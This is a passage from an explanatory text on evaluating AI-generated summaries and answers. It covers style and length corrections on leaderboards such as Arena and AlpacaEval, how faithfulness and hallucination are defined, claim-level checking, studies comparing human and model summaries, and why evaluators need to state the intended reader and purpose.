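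The formula also assumes that the reference has the ideal length. Sun and colleagues considered a penalty of this kind but rejected it because they thought this was "a fairly strong assumption". When the 18-word Harbour Street alert is the reference, the 60-word briefing scores 0.67 for containing two of its three facts, but the penalty with α = 2 lowers that score to 0.21. This is reasonable if the task is to write an alert, but not if it is to brief the council, which needs the longer summary.

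### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Statistical correction needs no reference text. The best-known example is the leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the one they prefer overall.

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is the same as in the reward models described earlier, but Arena gives each AI model a single strength, β, instead of giving each output a reward. It chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) explains that multiplying each strength by 400/ln 10 and adding 1,000 gives the leaderboard scale. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in its favor.

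LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which takes the difference in strength between models A and B and adds terms for the appearance of their answers:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The four z terms measure differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, LMSYS started with (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), which measures the difference relative to the combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalized each measure to make the coefficients γ comparable.

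Each AI model has its own strength β, so the length coefficient depends on variation between contests, such as whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. The length coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one normalized unit is a standard deviation, being one standard deviation longer than the opposing answer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249 = 1.28. Between two equally strong models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to 43 rating points.

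The coefficients also depend on which other variables are in the model. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high as when it controlled for both. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length.

Some ranks changed a great deal (models can share a rank when their ratings are too close to separate):

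| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared sixth place with two much smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, but afterwards it was well ahead of both. The leader stayed the same, which suggests that style, as far as these four features capture it, could not explain its position.

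Arena still uses this method. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, but its code, image and video leaderboards have only one version. In April 2025 the company tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the correction. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238.

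A correction made for one use may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company made the uncorrected ranking the default for search, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. *RSI Arena* fitted the same kind of model to two stages of its votes and got length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true values could be the same.

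Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, before any correction, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

### Length-controlled win rates

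The idea of correcting a leaderboard this way came from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise their models' win rates by making them write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction a few months before Arena's. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a regression predicts the AI judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

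The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This was useful to developers who wanted a cheap way to predict Arena results, but it doesn't show that the corrected win rate measures quality better. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its rankings also reflected voters' preference for longer answers. Most likely, the AI judge favoured long answers more than people did, and the correction removed the excess.

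### Whether a correction removes real quality

Longer answers may win because they contain more useful content. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) treats informativeness and length as separate biases in AI judges but notes that more informative answers are usually longer. LMSYS raises the same problem with its own method, giving the example of an answer with step-by-step reasoning, which may be both longer and better.

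Votes and word counts alone cannot show whether voters prefer longer answers or the extra facts in them. In an invented example, model P's answers average 200 words and contain five useful facts, and model Q's average 120 words and contain three. Every fact takes 40 words, voters care only about facts, and each additional fact adds 0.2 to the log odds of winning. P's two extra facts add 0.4, so P wins about 60% of the time. A regression that includes word counts but not facts will estimate that each extra word adds 0.005 to the log odds. It then attributes P's whole advantage to its 80 extra words (80 × 0.005 = 0.4) and gives P and Q the same corrected rating.

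Now suppose the voters ignore facts and simply like long answers, with each word adding 0.005. The votes and the corrected ratings would follow the same pattern as before. The correction would have removed real quality in the first case and a general preference for length in the second, but nobody could tell the two cases apart from the votes and word counts alone.

Scale AI's results show this ambiguity in practice. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, so loading time was probably a proxy for something else. Scale AI suggests that users assumed slower answers were more thorough, but acknowledges that factors missing from the model could explain the preferences for both style and loading time.

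The choice of features to correct for also matters. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of AI models by clinicians, corrects for length, headers, lists, bold text and the presence of citations. But a clinician who has to verify a dose may well regard a citation as part of the substance. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for a tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of contest. This correction is much easier to defend, because an answer's position does not affect its quality.

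A rating corrected by style control is still informative, because it estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had similar length and formatting. It also gives developers less reason to pad answers, and publishing both rankings shows how much a model's position depends on style. These are good reasons to report the corrected rating next to the original, but they don't justify calling it a measure of substance with style removed.

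Setting the length of answers in an experiment can work better than correcting for it afterwards. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how training in a certain style changed the rate at which a model's answers disclosed information, and at first adjusted for answer length. The adjustment reversed the direction of the effect. Training had itself made the answers much shorter, so holding length constant removed part of the effect being measured. The study dropped the adjustment and instead assigned target lengths, comparing the versions of the model at each target.

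Evaluators can do the same with judgments of quality. For example, they can ask every model for answers of 100, 200 and 400 words to the same prompts and compare the models at each target length. LMSYS also hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Models don't always meet the target. In the Korean study, when the target was 800 characters, the original model's median answer had 1,062 characters and one trained version's had 620. Evaluators therefore have to say in advance whether the target is a maximum or a range, and how they will treat answers that miss it.

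A stated requirement also determines how a difference in length should count. If the Harbour Street task is an alert of 25 words or fewer, the 60-word summary fails, however much judges like it. If the task is a briefing of up to 80 words that explains the cause, the 60-word summary qualifies, and its extra words count in its favour because they give facts the council member needs. When users differ in how much they want to read, the evaluator can test several lengths and report each result. If the aim is to measure preference itself, the evaluator should start with the uncorrected votes.

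## Defining fidelity to the source

A length limit is easy to check, but judges can check accuracy only after the evaluator has said what it means. Take one sentence from an invented summary of the Harbour Street article:

> Eastfield residents should boil tap water for one minute before drinking it.

The article doesn't mention how long to boil the water, so the sentence fails a strict test of source fidelity. It passes on factuality, because one minute at a rolling boil is standard public-health advice in most places. The sentence also leaves out the Thursday deadline, so as a complete summary it would do badly on *coverage*, the share of the source's important content that a text includes. If judges are asked only whether the sentence is "accurate", each has to choose among these tests, and two careful judges can give opposite answers.

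### Support and coverage come apart

A text can be faithful to its source and still leave out most of what matters. Huang, Laban and colleagues (*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, 2023) had language models summarize sets of ten news articles about the same event and include points on which the articles differed. Human raters found 98% of the sentences in GPT-3.5's summaries faithful, but the summaries covered only 36% of the differing answers the researchers had collected from the articles.

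Automated ratings of completeness and faithfulness were also only weakly correlated (0.26) in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026). This suggests only that neither score can substitute for the other. The paper interprets the result as a sign of a possible trade-off, but a trade-off would normally produce a negative correlation.

Judges may also be good at detecting added or altered facts but poor at detecting missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI judges that check clinical notes against transcripts of consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions,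 which leave no text for the judge to examine.

Detection improved when the AI judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If an evaluator asks an AI judge for "any errors", the result will therefore mostly measure whether the transcript supports what the note says, even if the instructions mention omissions.

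### What researchers mean by hallucination

Researchers often call unsupported or false content a *hallucination*, but they differ on what the content should be checked against. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, including 31 of summaries. Most compared the text with its input. Seven used outside knowledge, and in 11 the basis for comparison was unclear. Five did not define hallucination.

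Some definitions mixed different qualities. One, for medical text, combined coverage with accuracy by including "missing or incorrect information" that could lead to errors in treatment. Under another, a text got the bad score "even if there is one stuff that is not correct", and the judge had to decide what counted as correct.

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that a definition specify three things:

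- the evidence that judges check the text against, such as the source or outside knowledge
- whether a claim is an error only if the evidence contradicts it, or also if the evidence doesn't support it
- how finely judges classify errors, for example yes or no, or by type

The second choice alone could change whether the boiling sentence counts as faithful, because the article neither supports nor contradicts "for one minute". Examples would help judges apply such rules, but only six of the 64 evaluations included any.

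### Added background and inference

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, show how much the treatment of background knowledge matters. They labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by language models. If D is the source document, E is knowledge of the world and s is a sentence, then D ⊨ s means that s follows logically from D. The main categories were:

| Category | Condition | Share of sentences |
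|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D states everything in s, perhaps in other words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but the reader has to infer it | 13% |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | s follows from D and E together, but not from D alone | 9% |
| Unfaithful | D contradicts s, or D and E together don't support it | 15% |

The few remaining sentences were ambiguous or stated no facts. In an example of the third category, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. To connect the two statements, a reader needs to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket.

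An evaluator who accepts only explicit support would score these summaries at 61%. Allowing inference raises the score to 74%, and allowing true background raises it to 83%. The effect is larger for some models. GPT-5 had 6% unfaithful sentences, but another 16% were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge, so its error rate could be from 6% to 22%, depending on the rule. AI judges mostly labeled the sentences that needed outside knowledge as faithful, even when their instructions defined the categories, so evaluators can't assume that an AI judge will apply the strict rule.

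The right rule depends on the task. An official summary of a law should probably add nothing, while a news story about a research paper has to explain terms that the paper doesn't define. If the evaluator allows background, somebody has to check that it is true, because comparing it with the source won't show whether it is. The Harbour Street article contains neither the correct instruction, "boil for one minute", nor the incorrect one, "boil for ten seconds".

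A definition of fidelity also needs a rule for inferences. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition that counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source or is not "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" by it. "Repairs should finish within two days of the burst" passes because the article gives both times. "The council's delay caused the burst" does not follow from the article, but some judges would say that the article heavily implies it. Judges therefore need to see examples of both acceptable and unacceptable inferences.

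### Checking claim by claim

Judges can give one verdict on a whole text, or check each sentence or each claim. Among 44 papers in which people evaluated summaries of 150 words or more, Krishna and colleagues found that 37 asked for judgments of the whole summary and only six used smaller units. They then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Under one protocol, three people rated the faithfulness of each whole summary. Under the other, three people marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses:

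score = (1/n) × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

where n is the number of clauses and each F is 1 if the source supports the clause and 0 if it doesn't.

On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an average of many yes-or-no answers tends to vary less than a single rating. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different annotators. Both protocols ranked the systems in the same order, so the clearest benefits were more precise scores and a record of where the errors were. That record is useful because people who rate a text as a whole can miss factual errors when the wording is confident.

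The method is slow for long texts, and Krishna and colleagues tested two ways to save time. Scores from a random half of the clauses correlated with the full results at 0.78 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau), although the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Highlighting source passages that seemed relevant did not help much. Annotators identified planted errors with 93% accuracy without highlights and 92% with them, and most said they had to read the whole source anyway. The guidelines therefore recommend judging small units, checking only some of them when the budget is tight, and not relying on highlights alone.

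Here is the method applied to an invented summary of the Harbour Street article:

> A water main under Harbour Street burst on Tuesday, leaving about 900 homes in Northside without water. Repairs should finish within two days of the burst. Until Wednesday night, Eastfield residents should boil tap water for one minute before drinking it. The pipe dates from 1961.

| Claim | Result of checking the article |
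|---|---|
| 1. A main under Harbour Street burst | Stated |
| 2. It burst on Tuesday | Stated |
| 3. About 900 homes in Northside have no water | Stated |
| 4. Repairs should finish within two days of the burst | Inferred from the times given |
| 5. Eastfield residents should boil tap water before drinking it | Stated |
| 6. They should boil it for one minute | Absent, but true |
| 7. They should do this until Wednesday night | Contradicted (at least Thursday evening) |
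| 8. The pipe dates from 1961 | Stated |

The score depends on both the rule and the unit:

| What counts as supported | By claim | By sentence | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 5/8 = 0.63 | 2/4 = 0.50 | Fail |
| Stated or inferred | 6/8 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Fail |
| Stated, inferred or true background | 7/8 = 0.88 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Fail |

None of these scores measures coverage. A summary that said only "A water main burst" would get 1.0. A system could also raise its score from 7/8 to 10/11, or 0.91, by adding three trivial but true claims, without correcting the dangerous mistake. To measure coverage, the evaluator has to list the facts that the reader needs and check whether the summary contains each of them. For the alert, these are the instruction to boil water, the Thursday deadline and the loss of supply in Northside, and this summary contains two of the three.

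Counting all claims equally also gives the wrong deadline, which could make someone ill, the same penalty as a wrong year for the pipe. Krishna and colleagues weighted all units equally but acknowledged that some matter more. Suppose the evaluator assigns in advance a weight of 8 to each of the three claims about boiling water and a weight of 1 to each of the other five. With inference and true background allowed, the summary scores 21/29, or 0.72. If it had the right deadline but the wrong year for the pipe, it would score 28/29, or 0.97. Without weights, both versions score 0.88.

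The weights are hard to justify. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Its developers chose these numbers because they kept the ranking of models stable, but that doesn't establish that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Judges may also disagree about how serious an error is. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.177. With written definitions of the grades it was 0.662, though for a different pair of models and a larger set of details. Evaluators who use weights should write such definitions first and report the unweighted score as well.

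### People's summaries against five models

The choice between source and outside evidence changed one result in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. For each of 1,820 inputs, three annotators scored the unlabelled summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria and then ranked them.

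The researchers accepted only the 167 of 787 candidate annotators whose scores correlated well with those of experts. Alpha was at least 0.70 for every criterion on every dataset, but the researchers had also removed annotators who disagreed too much with the others, which raises agreement.

Human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. On conciseness, the human summaries differed statistically significantly only from Gemini's. The five models also acted as judges, with none judging its own summaries. In their overall comparisons, the human summary beat each model's 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more than the 66% to 90% among human annotators.

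The study's definition of faithfulness is partly about factuality. Annotators had to judge whether every claim was "factually accurate", checking the source first but consulting other credible references for general knowledge that the source assumes. A summary could therefore add true background without losing points.

A separate automated analysis shows how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues used four tools that split summaries into claims and check each one. With both the source and web pages as evidence, people's summaries scored higher than the models' on average. The researchers then turned off web search, so that a claim counted as supported only if the source supported it:

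| Dataset | Source | People's summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| SciNews | Research papers | 0.689 | 0.741 |
| DiverseSumm | Sets of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| VISTA | Recorded conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EurLexSum | EU legislation in 24 languages | 0.850 | 0.787 |

On SciNews, the human summaries scored lower than those of all five models. They are news articles about research papers, written for general readers, and they explain things that the papers leave out. A check against the source alone counts these explanations as unsupported even when they are true. When web evidence was allowed again, the human score rose to about the level seen on the other datasets. So the models stayed closer to the papers, and the background that the journalists added was mostly verifiable.

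This explanation is plausible, but the rise may overstate how accurate the journalists were. Their articles are published online, so a web search could return the article itself, or a copy, as evidence for its own claims. All four tools also used GPT-5.4 to extract and verify claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The source-only results for the other four datasets avoid the first problem, and in those results people still led by about 0.06.

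### Why earlier results favoured models

Three years earlier, Pu, Gao and Wan had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023). For each of five tasks, two annotators compared pairs of summaries for 50 inputs and chose the better one in each pair. On every task, they preferred the summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human references.

Liu and colleagues attribute such results partly to overall judgments, in which smooth writing can make up for missing information. But their own annotators also gave overall judgments, and they preferred the text written by people. Asking for overall judgments therefore isn't enough to produce a preference for model-written text, so other differences between the studies must also affect the results.

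One of them is the definition of an error. Pu and colleagues also had annotators count sentences with hallucinations, so their case for the models didn't rest on overall preference alone. They counted additions that were absent from the source as errors, whether or not they were true, and reported what share of the errors these made up. From those shares, one can estimate how many errors actually conflicted with the source:

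| Task | All errors, GPT-4 | All errors, people | Conflicts with source, GPT-4 | Conflicts with source, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Several news articles | 5 | 62 | 3 | 17 |
| Cross-lingual news | 16 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 151 | 26 | 44 |

People made 3.5 times as many errors as GPT-4 by the original count. Excluding additions reduces that ratio to about 1.7 and eliminates the gap for computer code. This estimate favors people, since some of their additions were surely false, but they still had far more conflicts in summaries of several news articles. The source-only rule therefore explains much of the difference in errors, but not all of it.

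The quality of the references probably explains some of the rest. Pu and colleagues took their references from the kinds of sources that existing datasets use, and noted that some were incomplete or hard to read. For the cross-lingual task, they used Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the output. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), freelance writers wrote new summaries, which raters scored much higher than the original references in two popular news datasets. According to Liu and colleagues, the models did roughly as well as these writers.

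Longer sources may also favour human writers. When Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length, AI judges rated human writers higher on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. Their datasets include novels of more than 100,000 words, while most earlier comparisons used short news articles. The models in the 2026 study were also much newer, so weaker models are unlikely to explain the change.

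Some of the "human" references were also based on model output. The experts who wrote the references for *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024) worked from chapter synopses generated by language models. The references in DiverseSumm began as questions and answers that GPT-3.5 drafted and people checked, and it is unclear how these became summaries that annotators could compare with the models' prose. However, Liu and colleagues collected 120 new summaries from people who were forbidden to use AI. With these summaries, people's lead over the models on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets, so the origins of the old references can't be the only reason for that lead. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 24 new summaries per dataset.

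Overall judgments may still have affected the earlier results, since the 2026 annotators scored the criteria before they ranked the summaries. To isolate the effect, an evaluator could randomly assign annotators to two groups that see the same summaries. One group would rank them immediately, while the other would score the criteria first. If only the first group preferred the models, that would directly support the explanation Liu and colleagues propose.

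## Stating the reader and the use

The right length for the Harbour Street summary depended on who would read it and why, and so did the treatment of added background. When an evaluator doesn't name the reader and the use, each judge has to imagine them. Here is an invented summary of a hospital stay, in the shorthand that British doctors use:

> 71F, 4/7 admission with CAP and AKI. Metformin held, repeat U&E 1/52 before restarting. Amoxicillin to finish Fri. CXR 6/52.

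A family doctor can read this discharge note in seconds and learn that a 71-year-old woman spent four days in hospital with pneumonia and a sudden loss of kidney function. The hospital stopped metformin, her diabetes medicine, and wants a blood test in a week before anyone restarts it. She finishes her antibiotic on Friday and needs a chest X-ray in six weeks. The patient would probably recognise little in the note beyond the names of her medicines. The note is very good for the doctor but dangerous for her, because if she doesn't know that "held" in the note means stopped, she may go on taking the metformin she has at home.

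### What a statement of purpose contains

Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, argued that it is "impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for". The paper divides purpose into the situation in which people will read a summary, the knowledge they bring to it, and the use they make of it, such as replacing the source or deciding whether to read it. A usable *statement of purpose* also needs to say which failures cost most, because judges often have to choose between texts with different faults. For the hospital summary, it might read:

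> The reader is the patient's family doctor, who knows her long-term conditions and usual medicines but nothing about this hospital stay. The doctor will read the summary just before a ten-minute appointment and use it to decide which medicines she should take and which tests to order. The worst failure is misreporting or omitting a change to her medicines, followed by omitting a test or date. Leaving out how the illness developed matters little. The summary should have 60 words or fewer and contain nothing that isn't in the hospital record.

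This settles several questions on which careful judges could otherwise disagree, and a statement written for the patient would settle some of them the other way:

| Feature of a summary | Reader is the doctor | Reader is the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens "acute kidney injury" to "AKI" | Acceptable | A fault |
| Explains that metformin treats diabetes | A fault, because the doctor knows this | Useful |
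| Mentions the stopped medicine but not the blood test | A serious fault | A serious fault |
| Has a warm, reassuring tone | No credit | Some credit, if the instructions stay clear |

Judges could still disagree about whether a wrong X-ray date is worse than a missing one. A doctor should also check the statement, since an evaluator without medical training may misjudge which failures are serious.

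Even a detailed rating scale depends on a statement of who the reader is. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a scale for rating summaries of clinical notes. Its top score for clarity requires language "completely familiar" to the "target user". A rater who has the doctor in mind could give a summary written in medical shorthand a high score, while one who has the patient in mind would have to give it the lowest.

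### Giving judges the missing context

Chatbot users rarely state their purpose. Someone who asks "Is coffee good for you?" may have high blood pressure, which would make an answer about antioxidants and alertness a poor one. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied how judgments change when judges learn more about the user. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models. GPT-4o classed 76% of the queries as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information, with some queries given more than one label.

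They then generated the missing context in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each decided whether a query needed context. If it did, they wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For the coffee query, a question might be whether the user has high blood pressure.
2. The researchers kept the 1,881 queries that all three models said needed context. For each query they picked one model's questions at random and discarded any that the three models didn't all consider important. This left about nine questions per query.
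3. GPT-4o chose one answer to each question, so that the answers together described a consistent user.

Three pairs of language models answered the queries. In one condition neither the models nor the judges had the context, in another only the judges had it, and in the third both had it. For each pair and condition, three people judged the answers to each of 100 queries, giving 2,700 judgments. Five AI judges also compared the answers, and no model judged a pair that included its own answer.

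Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judges who gave the most common verdict, and reported that context raised it by 3 to 10 percentage points. All the increases among AI judges were statistically significant, but among people only the largest increase was significant, from 66.0% to 74.7%. The measure does not correct for chance agreement. Three people who chose at random between answer A, answer B and a tie would average 63%, and more if they chose ties less often. Without context, human agreement was between 66% and 71%, little more than guessing would produce.

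Judges also explained their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. When judges had context, the share of explanations that relied on surface properties such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Part of this fall may come from the categories themselves, because meeting the requirements in the context counted as a reason about content, and judges without context could not give that reason.

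The ranking of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash flipped (the remaining percentages are ties):

| Who had the context | GPT-4o wins, people | Gemini wins, people | GPT-4o wins, AI judges | Gemini wins, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Models and judges | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

The AI judges reversed their ranking of the same answers once they had the context. The human judges reversed theirs only when the models also had the context and wrote new answers, so the human result mainly suggests that GPT-4o adapted its answers better than Gemini did. The human samples are also small. The percentages imply that Gemini led by 40 wins to 33 when neither the models nor the judges had the context, which could easily be chance, and that GPT-4o led by 48 to 30 when both had it.

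People who had the context also followed a different procedure, marking whether each answer met each requirement before giving an overall preference. This checklist, as well as the context, may have influenced their preferences, just as scoring separate criteria first can influence an overall ranking.

The context has limits because models invented it. When Malaviya and colleagues had people check the questions for 154 queries, majorities judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic but only about 76% of the questions important. GPT-4o generated the details of each imagined user and was also one of the models compared on answering that user, which may have given it an advantage. Few real users have nine requirements for one answer, and the researchers did not test how the results change with fewer. An evaluator also can't learn from invented users how common each kind of user is, so a win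 rate with synthetic context does not predict what a real population would prefer. An evaluator who can ask real users about their needs should do that instead of inventing them.

However, leaving out the context does not make an evaluation neutral. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's ordinary answers as more relevant to Western, well-off, and young or middle-aged users than to others. This evidence is tentative because Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.28 for income, though at 0.65 for age.

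### Putting the need into the task

An evaluator can also write the reader's need into the task, so that both the system and the judges work from it. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) did this with InstruSum, a set of 100 BBC articles of about 1,200 words, each paired with a specific request. One request is for the views of Democrats and Republicans on trusting information from the World Health Organization, and another is for a timeline of what an article says about Ford.

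Annotators ranked five summaries of each article on overall quality given the request, missing information and irrelevant information. The researchers converted the ranks to scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and checked the factual errors that annotators had marked.

| Source of the summary | Overall | Missing information | Irrelevant information | Free of factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
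| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 2.60 | 3.44 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.90 | 3.47 | 2.96 | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.24 | 3.70 | 3.71 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 4.21 | 86% |
| Model's draft, edited by a person | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 86% |

These models are several generations old, but the comparison with ordinary summarization is still useful. Pu and colleagues found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 very similar on general news summaries, but here GPT-4 was clearly better. The factual error rate of text-davinci-002 was 36%, compared with 1% to 2% in an earlier study of general news summaries. A specific request can expose errors that would not appear in a general summary. In the Ford timeline, for example, the article dated one event only to September, and GPT-4 made up the year. But the researchers also selected complicated articles, so harder material may partly explain the larger differences.

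Judging was difficult even when the request was specific. Only about 5% of the workers who took the qualification tests passed, and they spent around 30 minutes on each task. Even so, agreement on the overall ranking, measured by alpha, was only 0.26, or 0.44 when the researchers converted the rankings to comparisons of two summaries. Judgments of overall quality also tracked missing information (0.61 on the same kind of agreement scale) more closely than irrelevant information (0.41). Liu and colleagues connect this with the known preference for longer text. But giving more weight to missing information may also be right for someone who needs a complete list of objections to a policy. We can't tell from the results which explanation is correct, because the requests give a topic and sometimes a format, but not what the reader will do with the summary or which failures matter most.

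### Measuring what people do with a text

Once the use is known, an evaluator can test the text directly by giving it to people and checking whether they do the task correctly. For the hospital summary, some doctors would decide on medicines and tests from the summary alone, others from the full record, and the evaluator would compare their decisions. Sparck Jones proposed the same design for librarians who choose books from summaries of reviews, but warned that it would need a large study because other things, such as prices, also affect what librarians buy.

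Researchers have used this approach for decades. *Automatic text summarization* (2019) describes the SUMMAC tests of the 1990s, in which people read either a full document or a summary of it and decided whether the document was relevant to a topic. The organisers scored their accuracy. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) measured how quickly and correctly people used summaries to answer questions, classify articles and judge how similar two articles were. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had investors and AI agents trade using only market reports, and judged the reports by the financial results. Profit is close to what an investor wants from such a report, but it also depends on luck, so such a test needs many trades.

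Performance can differ from what people say they like. For Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI assistant, some had one that suggested code as they typed, and others had one they could chat with. The table combines both kinds of assistant, except for accepted suggestions:

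| Model | Helpfulness rating (1–10) | Suggestions accepted | Time per task compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.19 | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.09 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |

Programmers rated the larger CodeLlama model below the smaller one, although those who used it worked faster. Chat users finished tasks 23% faster with the larger model (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%). The difference in accepted suggestions was not statistically significant. The larger model took about ten seconds to reply in chat, twice as long as the smaller one, which may have annoyed people without slowing their work much. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure. But programmers rated chat assistants as far more helpful than suggestions, even though the two groups performed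 about equally well. No assistant significantly changed how many tasks people completed, and tasks of a few minutes may not represent professional programming.

Readers' ratings of medical summaries can also differ from how well they understand them. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 150 people without medical training read summaries of research abstracts, written either by people or by GPT-4. They rated both kinds about equally, but answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The human summaries were also shorter on average, so extra length doesn't explain the higher scores.

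A study that collects only opinions would miss this. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a blinded trial in which assessors considered two-thirds of the AI summaries good enough to publish alongside medical reviews, but only a third of the human ones. The models and human authors differed from those in the study by Guo and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other. But the trial doesn't show which summaries readers would have understood better.

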